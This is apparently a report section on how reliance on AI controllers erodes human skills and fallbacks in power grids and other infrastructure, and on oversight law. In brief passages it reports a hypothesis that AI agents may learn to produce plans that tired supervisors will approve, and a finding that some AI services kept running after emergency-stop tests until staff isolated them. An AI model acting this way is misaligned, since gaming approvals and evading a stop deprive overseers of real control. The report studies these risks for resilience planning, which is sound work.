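Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators. If 5% of a plant's staff leave at random each year and their replacements have no manual experience, 60% of the staff will still have it after ten years, and 36% after twenty. If the oldest always leave first, nobody will have it after twenty years. The plant may run well throughout, so managers have little reason to notice the loss.

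### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good group to study because autopilots do most of their routine flying and a simulator can record every error. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they ever practised with all the main flying aids off.

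The pilots' physical control of the aircraft had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot. There were so few pilots that this difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but 15 still let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to trigger the warning. Half of the pilots triggered it four or more times.

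Pilots whose minds wandered more during the test made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills by closely following what the automation does. But they tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not show that automation caused the weaknesses. They also turned off some failure warnings and told the copilot not to volunteer help, which made the test harder than a normal flight. If grid staff are similar, they may still remember how to close a circuit breaker long after they have lost the habit of working out which one to close next.

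### Doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics adopted it. The four Polish clinics introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. In 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

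Doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused when the AI was off, which would be closer to misplaced trust than to skill decay.

The clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%. If it did so here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2), close to the 22.4% they found unaided. A change in patients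 or workload could therefore account for the whole fall in unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors who are used to it do worse when it is off.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

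| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without it, so any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, which gave them little reason to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect in that group.

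### Grid operators and plant staff

No published study appears to measure whether grid operators lose skill as their control rooms automate. The most direct evidence is their own accounts. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, interviewed 18 Nordic specialists in power station and grid control rooms and received questionnaires from 15 grid operators. Many of the specialists feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who would struggle when something went wrong. One questionnaire respondent called manual operation a thing of the past and asked, "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh, or will we forget". Eighty percent of the respondents expected more automation to make their work more efficient.

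Svensson also reports that Nordic operators have traditionally called up much of their balancing reserve by telephone. The trading period is shrinking from an hour to 15 minutes, so operators face four rounds of decisions an hour instead of one. One operator said that staff could not do their existing work by hand every 15 minutes. A fallback based on the old procedure could therefore fail even if staff stayed fully practised in it.

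Other evidence on control room staff is even more limited. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a way to measure operators' trust in a machine learning model that helps with contingency analysis, but tried it on only one participant. Burress, Grigoleit and Silva of the oil company Chevron, in *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, warn that automation may be eroding the skills of people who run petrochemical plants, but they draw on practical experience rather than measurements. There seems to be no comparable evidence on freight dispatchers.

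### Supervising AI agents

AI agents could make supervision harder because they carry out many steps on their own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervisors need. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps requesting approval, so people begin to approve out of habit. They also do less of the underlying work, so they become less able to recognise mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce plans that tired people will accept.

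This is a position paper with no new measurements. The evidence that supervisors take shortcuts is reasonable. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It includes the Polish colonoscopy study, personal accounts from programmers, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. None of these tested the same people before and after a long period of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

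The paper's remedies are more useful. One is to plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches, as airports do by projecting false images of weapons onto baggage scans. A grid company could put a few bad instructions into a list of 200 in a simulator and see whether the engineer approves the list. Repeating the test each year would show whether engineers were getting worse at catching errors, and would be better evidence of their oversight than a legal duty to keep a person in charge. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

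### Ukraine and Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also disabled devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so operators could not close the breakers there from the control room. Crews drove out and closed breakers by hand, and power was back within one to six hours. More than two months later, staff were still operating some equipment manually.

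The rest of Ukraine's power system kept running, so the crews did not have to balance the grid. They needed to know which breakers to close and in what order, and the breakers had local controls that still worked. The companies also had enough people to send.

Recovery time after a larger attack could depend heavily on staffing. Suppose a company must send crews to 600 substations and each visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. With 60 crews, each makes ten visits, and the work takes 7.5 hours. If remote switching has allowed the company to cut its crews to 15, each makes 40 visits and the work takes 30 hours, even if every crew member is as skilled as before.

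The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro had to run much of its business by hand after ransomware hit its computers on 19 March 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The plants that press aluminium into shapes for customers ran at about half their normal output in the first days and at 70 to 80% after a week, though the unit that makes parts for buildings almost stopped. Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, roughly $40 million.

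Hydro's recovery is good evidence that experienced people can keep a factory going, but it also fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. The retired workers could help because they learned the job before computers ran so much of it. A plant that automated thirty years ago would have far fewer such workers to call.

### Switches, telephones and paper

Even skilled staff need equipment they can operate without the software. When a company replaces a wall of dials and switches with screens, it often removes the only controls that would work if the screens failed. Bainbridge recommended wiring the most important readings directly to the control room and using computer displays for the detail, a compromise other engineers had proposed in 1977. Some nuclear operators told Svensson that their plants would need hardwired controls alongside any new digital ones.

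Telephones are losing a similar backup. Old copper lines carry power from batteries at the telephone exchange, so a simple handset works in a power cut. A fibre connection also needs power at the user's end. BT plans to close Britain's old telephone network by the end of January 2027, and AT&T plans to retire most of its US copper network by the end of 2029. Large grid operators usually have private links with their own backup power. Local grid companies and power stations may be less well prepared, and many lost voice contact during the Iberian blackout.

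Paper records need regular updating. A network diagram from 2019 will not show a line built in 2023, and a crew that relies on the diagram could send power into a section where someone is working.

After the attack in Ukraine, some American politicians wanted to bring back simpler equipment. In December 2019, Congress authorised $10 million for a two-year programme in which national laboratories and energy companies would study analogue devices and manual controls for the most critical parts of the grid. An electromechanical relay, for example, has no software for a hacker to change. When too much current flows through its coil, a magnetic force moves a metal arm and triggers the breaker.

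The programme has not led to a general return to analogue equipment. The task force that followed mainly published lists of weaknesses in industrial control systems and reference designs for more secure ones. Analogue devices can protect a line or switch a reactor, but they cannot forecast tomorrow's wind or choose among hundreds of batteries. They would be most useful for keeping a small part of the grid safe while engineers repaired the rest.

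### What simulators and drills can preserve

Bainbridge suggested that, to keep their skills, operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, use a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a plant generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate and expensive one. In medicine, Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* that simulation is effective against skill decay, but they found little agreement on when to schedule it.

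Each operator certificate issued by NERC, North America's grid reliability body, requires 30 hours of simulation training, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel. This can include emergency drills and practice at restarting a grid after a blackout. The certificates last three years, so the training averages ten hours a year. *Training for Operating Staff in Control Centres as One Key Factor* (2026) describes a European programme that includes restoration exercises and joint courses for neighbouring grid operators.

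Studies of health workers suggest roughly how often people need to practise. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in emergency airway care and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, doctors who had learned a heart ultrasound technique on a simulator lost over 30% of their proficiency after six months without using it. Much of this research covers beginners, so experienced grid operators may forget more slowly. Two or three sessions a year would be a sensible starting point, and NERC's ten hours would cover two half-days.

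More simulator practice would cost a national grid little. If 60 control-room operators each spent an eight-hour day in a simulator every four months, the training would take 1,440 working hours a year, less than one full-time job. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $144,000, plus the cost of the instructors and the simulator. A local company with six operators might have to share a simulator with neighbouring companies.

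What operators practise may matter more than how often they practise. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few faults each time. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training should teach general ways to diagnose faults. On AI in medicine, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

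A simulator also can't reveal a missing key, a flat battery or an out-of-date diagram. Staff have to turn off real equipment to find these problems. In November 2018, American utility crews and researchers spent a week on Plum Island, New York, trying to restart a small blacked-out grid while another team attacked its control systems. Few companies could hold an exercise like this often, but many could practise running a small part of their operation by hand.

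Drills do not replace missing staff, so the robotic warehouse in the earlier example would still be 400 pickers short if its robots stopped. But if people can reach the shelves, the warehouse could run a tenth of its floor from paper lists for one day every three months. With the same number of pickers working at a fifth of their normal speed, that section would lose 80% of its output that day. Four such days would reduce the warehouse's annual output by about 0.09%, and staff would learn whether the lists gave the correct locations for items.

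## Whether conventional software and people could replace AI controllers

If an AI controller fails, people can hand some of its work to conventional software, which did most of these jobs before learned models arrived and still does many of them. Whether it could take over again depends on the job and on whether anyone has kept the older software working.

### What could take over each task

The fastest layers of the grid need no substitute, because they are already conventional. Companies use learned models, or are introducing them, mostly for slower work:

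| Task | Conventional substitute | What people could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and wind | Older statistical model, or last week's figures | Adjust those figures by hand |
| Scheduling power stations | Mixed-integer optimisation | Make a cautious plan using a few large stations |
| Bidding for batteries | Fixed daily timetable | The same |
| Ordering stock | Reorder rule | Order by telephone |
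| Planning delivery rounds | Routing program or fixed routes | Plan usable routes on a map |
| Reading shipping documents | Standard electronic forms | Read them, slowly |
| Picking mixed items from a bin | None ready | Pick them, with far more staff |
| Finding weeds by camera | None, but the farmer can spray everything | Hoe a small area |
| Driving on open ground | Only fixed, marked tracks | Drive, if there is a cab |

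Scheduling is the task that conventional software could best take over from AI. Choosing which power stations to run tomorrow is a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which means that some of the answers are amounts (250 MW) and others are yes-or-no choices (start this station or leave it off). A hundred stations allow about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off, but a solver doesn't have to try them all. If every plan that leaves station A off must cost more than a plan already found, the solver can drop all of those combinations at once. Grid operators have used such programs for about twenty years. The programs need a forecast, which doesn't have to come from a learned model.

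Stock ordering can use an even simpler rule, known as (s,S). Staff reorder when stock falls to *s*, and order enough to bring it back to *S*. Suppose a shop sells 40 boxes a day and deliveries take two days. With *s* = 100 and *S* = 300, the shop orders 200 boxes when it has 100 left, sells about 80 before the lorry arrives, and has 20 to spare. A clerk could follow this rule from a card on the shelf. The shop would run out if sales jumped above 50 a day during the wait, a jump that a learned forecast might have predicted.

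Conventional software is worst at recognising things. Engineers spent decades writing rules to identify objects in camera images, but the rules tended to fail when the light changed or one object covered another. People recognise objects easily but slowly, so how much of this work they could take over depends on how many workers are available, as in the earlier estimate of a warehouse short of 400 pickers.

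AI controllers would be hardest to replace in a job too irregular for written rules and too fast for people. Such jobs are hard to find on today's grids, where the fastest work is also the most regular. Choosing among thousands of batteries several times a minute could become one if operators relied on a learned model for it, though conventional optimisation software could probably still find a usable answer.

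### What worse forecasts would cost

Suppose a grid operator serving 40 GW of demand loses its machine-learning forecasts and returns to an older method, raising its typical forecast error from 2% to 3%. The operator holds reserves equal to three times the typical error to cover days when the forecast is further off.

| | Learned forecast | Older forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW |
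| Reserve | 2.4 GW | 3.6 GW |

The operator needs another 1.2 GW of reserve. If it pays £10 per megawatt per hour for power stations to stand ready, the extra reserve costs 1,200 × £10 × 8,760 hours, or about £105 million a year. Balancing Britain's grid cost £3,093 million in the year to March 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). Losing the forecasts would add about 3% to that bill but would not interrupt the electricity supply.

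These inputs are assumptions. The assumed average demand of 40 GW is too high, since British demand ranged from 18.1 to 38.2 GW in March 2026. At 25 GW, the extra reserve would cost about £66 million. However, the assumed price could be too low. At the £100 per megawatt-hour implied by NESO's savings estimate for Volta, an extra error of 0.4 GW would cost about £350 million a year, or 11% of the balancing bill.

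Britain's recent experience supports the claim that bad forecasts cost money without causing blackouts. At the end of March 2026 NESO was still rebuilding its national demand models to use machine learning, so it had apparently relied mainly on older models that year. Its day-ahead forecasts were wrong by 682 MW on average, compared with 628 MW over the previous five years. On 29 March one was wrong by 5.5 GW, mostly because of errors in predicting solar output. Solar had peaked at 10.8 GW the day before but reached only 4.1 GW that day. A reserve of three times the average error would have covered only about 2 GW. Yet the frequency never stayed more than 0.3 Hz from its target for over a minute that month, presumably because staff had newer forecasts by the afternoon and enough spare power stations.

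Spare power stations are not always available. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) describes a heatwave during which NESO twice had to warn the market that spare capacity was running short. On 24 June NESO spent £9.1 million on trades, more of it on spare capacity than on anything else. An operator that needed another 1.2 GW on a day like that might not be able to buy it at any price.

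### When the older methods are no longer available

The operator in the reserve example may not always be able to hire the extra 1.2 GW. If better forecasts let it manage with 2.4 GW for ten years, the owners of the unused stations would earn nothing from keeping them ready and would close them. If the forecasts then failed, the operator couldn't quickly replace the lost capacity, because a new power station takes years to build. Retailers could get into the same position by using accurate forecasts to justify smaller warehouses. In both cases, the older method depended on a margin that AI had allowed people to remove.

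Batteries may have a similar effect on manual dispatch. NESO dispatched about 900 gigawatt-hours from batteries in the first three months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. If each instruction ran a 5 MW battery for half an hour, that would be about 4,000 instructions a day. Without software, engineers would have to rely on a few large gas-fired stations, which is possible only while those stations exist.

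Older software also goes out of date when nobody runs it. A scheduling program needs security fixes, a current model of the network and someone who remembers why it rejects certain inputs. If NESO kept a copy of the balancing systems it plans to shut down in 2028 and never updated it, by 2030 the copy would lack two years of new lines, batteries and market rules.

A change in data formats can make even a well-maintained program useless. Suppose the old scheduling program was built to read one output figure per half hour from each of 300 power stations, while the new system receives a figure every five minutes from each of 5,000 batteries, along with the energy left in each. The old program has no field for the energy figure, so it might schedule a battery that is already empty. Someone would have to write a converter during the emergency, which could take weeks.

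Staff who could once have taken over from the AI may have left or lost the skill. Specialist engineers would also be scarce if many companies needed them at once. If it takes 40 engineers three months to restore conventional control at one company, a single failure is manageable. But if 300 companies lose the same AI service and only 3,000 suitable engineers exist, they can help only 75 companies at a time, and the last group regains control after a year.

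Engineers could always rebuild an older system with enough time and money, but dependence becomes irreversible in practice once rebuilding takes longer than users can wait. The cheapest way to prevent this is probably to keep the old method running alongside the new one and compare their results every day. A team of five at £100,000 each would cost £500,000 a year, less than 0.5% of the extra reserve cost in the example. The comparison would also show when the old method was becoming too inaccurate to rely on.

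### Keeping AI inside fixed limits

Operations research, the mathematics of planning with limited resources, offers a way to use AI while keeping a substitute ready. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more freedom an AI system has to act, the more explicit its limits should be. In the paper's "propose-then-certify" design, a learned model suggests an action and a conventional optimiser checks it against fixed constraints. If the action breaks a constraint, the optimiser adjusts it to comply.

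Grid operators already have suitable constraints. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must survive the sudden loss of any single line or power station. Suppose two lines run from north to south and each can carry 600 MW. A learned model proposes sending 1,000 MW of cheap wind power south, 500 MW on each line. If one line tripped, the other would overload because it would have to carry all 1,000 MW. The optimiser therefore cuts the transfer to 600 MW and gets the other 400 MW from stations in the south. It needs no information about how the model reached its proposal.

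The design also calls for planning against bad conditions instead of average ones. Suppose an operator must choose between two plans for the summer:

| | Normal summer | Extreme heatwave | Average cost if heatwave chance is 1% | Average cost if heatwave chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | £1 million | £20 million | £1.19 million | £2.9 million |
| Plan B | £1.5 million | £5 million | £1.54 million | £1.85 million |

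A model trained on past summers might put the chance of a heatwave at 1% and choose plan A. If the true chance could be anything up to 10%, the cautious choice is plan B, because its worst average cost is lower. In mathematical terms, the operator picks the plan π that minimises the largest expected cost over a set of plausible probabilities *P*:

**minimise over π: the maximum over *P* of the expected cost of π**

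The answer depends on how wide that set is. If the operator allowed for a heatwave chance of no more than 2%, plan A would still be the best choice.

Monitoring then determines when to stop using the model. Dai and colleagues give the example of a factory and its distribution centre, where the fallback is designed in advance rather than improvised by people. Software checks for signs of trouble, such as late deliveries or wild swings in orders. When one of these passes a threshold, the system switches to a simple stock rule like the one above. If the trouble continues, a named person has to authorise what happens next.

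The paper is conceptual and does not test the whole design. Its closest evidence comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which players run a simulated supply chain and usually order far too much after a shortage. In a 2025 study that Simchi-Levi co-wrote, AI agents ran the chain at lower cost than human teams. Dai and colleagues attribute the gains more to the rules around the agents, such as budget caps that blocked panic orders, than to the agents' reasoning. The game has no missing data or broken lorries, so the result is modest support for using the design on a grid. Al-Refai and colleagues found only limited use of formal verification and live monitoring for AI agents in the fields they surveyed.

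Fixed limits protect only against dangers that somebody has written down. The Iberian blackout began with rising voltage, so a checker that tested only power flows might have approved every action that morning. Bad inputs, such as the overstated battery figures that NESO found, can also make a checker approve unworkable plans. Switching to the fallback will not help if it uses the same faulty data as the AI model.

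### Conventional software written by AI

AI could also reduce dependence on AI controllers by writing conventional software to replace them. A scheduling program written by an AI model runs on a company's own computers and keeps working if the model is later withdrawn.

AI has recently made one kind of software checking much easier, which weakens the usual objection that nobody can check so much machine-written code. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, and it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026),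 the libraries came from a Google project that tests widely used code by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs.

Claude turned those tests into formal statements, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test programs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

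Nobody has to read the proofs to trust them. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI model sometimes writes nonsense. A grid company could therefore accept AI-written code without trusting the model or its vendor.

People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Suppose an engineer asks for a scheduler with a proof that it never overloads a line. A program that switches off every power station would meet that requirement. The engineer also has to specify that supply must equal demand, that batteries can't deliver energy they don't have, and so on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that reviewers must examine the mathematical model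 of the machine that runs the program, since a mistake there can undermine every proof.

AI models are less reliable at writing these descriptions than at writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a test in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. Nearly all were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on matching what the software did. In one case, Claude essentially described the textbook version of the method instead of the program it was given. The example is hard to dismiss, even though Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services and so have a reason to stress the need for experts.

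Maintenance is the larger problem for a fallback. If the trading period changes from 30 minutes to 15, engineers have to change the scheduler and prove it correct again, which could be very slow without AI. The best-known hand-verified program, an operating system core called seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code and took experts years to verify. Engineers could instead abandon the proof and test the new version, as they do with most software now. This would keep the service running, but with less assurance that the scheduler is correct.

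The company would therefore still depend on AI, but with a much longer buffer time. An AI controller that chooses each battery's output has to work every few minutes, while an AI programmer is needed only when the rules or equipment change. If that happens once a year and people can rewrite the affected part in three months, losing the AI would be only an inconvenience. A newly discovered security flaw could shorten the buffer to days. Companies could prepare by asking for small, plain programs in a common language, and by having their own engineers make at least one change a year without AI.

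### Replacing the vendor or replacing AI

Many companies plan for the loss of an AI system by lining up a second vendor. This reduces the first vendor's leverage, but the company needs AI as much as before. A conventional fallback covers more kinds of failure, usually with worse performance:

| What goes wrong | Does a second AI vendor help? | Does a conventional fallback help? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor goes bankrupt or raises its price | Yes | Yes |
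| A government orders the vendor to cut off service | Yes, if the second vendor is outside its reach | Yes |
| A cloud provider used by both vendors fails | No | Yes, if it runs on site |
| Both models make the same mistake | No | Probably |
| The company loses its stock records | No | No |

Leach (2026) warns in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* that most companies rent AI from a few providers, and that two apparently separate services may use the same model or cloud. Suppose each of two services is down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both will be down together for about 44 hours, so adding the second service only halves the downtime.

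Dai and colleagues consider using one AI model to check another a weak safeguard, because the two often share training data and blind spots. The same applies to a replacement model. If the first model failed because its training data included no 38°C day in June, the second model's data may not include one either.

Switching to another model also takes time because an operator would have to test it before giving it control. In the simulated home described earlier, language models given the same instructions performed very differently. Leach, who works for an industry group and wrote with contributions from a vendor of recovery tools, argues that a company has not recovered until it has validated the restored system's behaviour. By that standard, a model that takes an hour to connect and three weeks to test has a substitution time of about three weeks. Testing the second model in advance would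 remove most of the delay, but the company would have to repeat the tests whenever either vendor changed its model.

A company also has to be able to stop the first system. Several security chiefs told Leach that in tests of their emergency stops, some AI services kept running until staff isolated them step by step. If an old controller and its replacement both send instructions to the same batteries, the result could be worse than having no controller at all. A realistic drill would therefore start by disconnecting the AI system completely and running the conventional fallback for a few hours before staff tried the second vendor.

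## Laws and rules on manual override and human oversight

A company that switches off its AI system for a day as a drill loses some output and may discover that it cannot cope without it. Few companies will do this regularly unless a regulator makes them. Most current and planned rules require something easier, such as a qualified person in the control room or a button that stops the system.

### What a rule can require

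Suppose a regional grid company uses an AI controller to set the output of 60 small generators. A regulator could impose any of these requirements:

| Requirement | What it means here | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | An engineer accepts each new set of outputs | The engineer approves out of habit, or too late |
| Power to intervene | An engineer can change any output at any time | Nobody notices that a change is needed |
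| Shutdown control | One command stops the controller | Nobody can run the generators afterwards |
| Tested fallback | Staff regularly run the generators without the controller | The real emergency differs from the test |
| Reporting | The company tells the regulator what the controller does and how it has failed | The regulator ignores the reports |

An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a stop button exists. Testing a fallback takes a day of staff time and some lost output, and the company has to repeat the test every year or so. This is probably why laws require stop buttons more often than tested fallbacks.

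### A stop button with nobody to take over

At six in the evening, each of the 60 generators is producing 5 MW, or 300 MW in total. The controller starts behaving oddly, so an engineer presses the button, which shuts down all the generators and leaves the region short of 300 MW. Power stations elsewhere can supply 100 MW. To restore the other 200 MW, staff have to restart 40 generators by phoning the sites one at a time. At six minutes a call, one engineer can restart ten an hour.

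| Engineers who know how | Time to restart 40 generators | Electricity not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 minutes | 80 MWh |
| 2 | 2 hours | 200 MWh |
| 0 | Until the controller is back | 200 MWh every hour |

The override button works equally well in all three cases. But without trained engineers, staff would have good reason not to press it, even if the controller was making expensive mistakes.

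Switching off when the controller stops is safe for an individual generator but not for the region. If the generators held their last output instead, staff would have some time to take over before demand changed much.

Trained engineers may also become harder to hire. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume permanent automation is close. This could happen even if the assumption is wrong, because young people will not train for a job they expect to disappear.

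### When EU law treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest law on human oversight, but its oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Ports, warehouses and farms are not on that list.

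Some farm robots fall under product rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU is moving to a sectoral approach for machinery, so that the machinery regulation and the AI Act do not overlap. EU machinery law already requires most machines to have an emergency stop. On a robotic weeder, the stop protects people near the blades, but it does not give the farmer another way to weed the field.

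In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component. The new wording, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in a recital that the system's provider determines this purpose, and that a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. (Recitals guide courts but do not bind them.)

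It is therefore hard to say which of the AI systems described earlier would count. These are judgements, since no court has ruled on the new definition:

| AI system | High-risk infrastructure AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector that opens circuit breakers | Yes | It exists to protect people and equipment |
| Model that sets a grid's spare capacity | Unclear | It is meant partly to save money, but an error could contribute to a blackout |
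| Battery bidding software | Probably not | It is meant to earn money, and one battery's failure rarely endangers anyone |
| Planner for warehouse robots | No | Warehouses are not on the list |

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk and do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which could cover some forecasting tools.

A recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. Read literally, this description fits an AI dispatcher less well the more a grid needs it. A court might well reject that reading, because the Act's definition of a safety component still covers any component whose failure endangers people. But a vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk rules has a reason to describe its product as an efficiency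 tool.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
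- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a company using a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A grid company could not, for example, assign oversight to a night guard who lacks that training or authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but a person does not have to approve every action. The Act requires confirmation before action only for some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to agree on a match.

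Engineers at the French grid operator RTE are already designing tools with the Act in mind. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents use RTE's simulation software to study the grid. One agent proposes a plan, an engineer approves it, and other agents run the simulations, returning to the engineer at each new stage. In early tests, an agent carried out a contingency analysis on a grid model as large as RTE's own.

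Such a tool may not be high-risk, because it studies the grid without operating it. Picault and Goubet still cite the Act's oversight duty as a reason for their design, so the law may influence more systems than it covers. Their software can also export a study as an ordinary program, mainly so that people can audit it. An engineer could presumably rerun that program if the agents were unavailable.

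Article 14 does not require the overseer to be able to run the infrastructure after stopping the AI. The company in the earlier example could satisfy it even if it had no engineer who knew how to restart a generator. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require people to practise working without the system.

### The new dates

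These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The oversight duties are unchanged, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

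The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says the EU has only given itself more time, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The delay does have a practical effect on the infrastructure discussed here, because companies have another 16 months to install AI systems before the duties begin.

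The EU's 2024 AI Act largely exempted high-risk systems already in service when the rules started, unless their design later changed significantly. Public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. A private grid company that installed a controller just before the deadline might run it for years without meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but NERC's standard PER-003 allows only people with a valid NERC certificate to hold the real-time control-room jobs on which the grid's reliability depends. NERC didn't write the standard with AI in mind, but it means a company can't leave an AI system in sole charge of a control room.

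Another NERC standard, EOP-008, covers the loss of a control centre, for example through fire or a communications failure. Each operator must have a plan to get backup facilities fully working within two hours. It must test the plan every year, and the test must include running on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

A backup centre protects a company more against losing a building than against losing its software, because the two centres may run the same programs. A faulty AI model could therefore be in both. Under EOP-008, the main and backup facilities must not depend on each other. Two centres that rent the same model from the same vendor could arguably comply, since each depends on the vendor, not the other centre.

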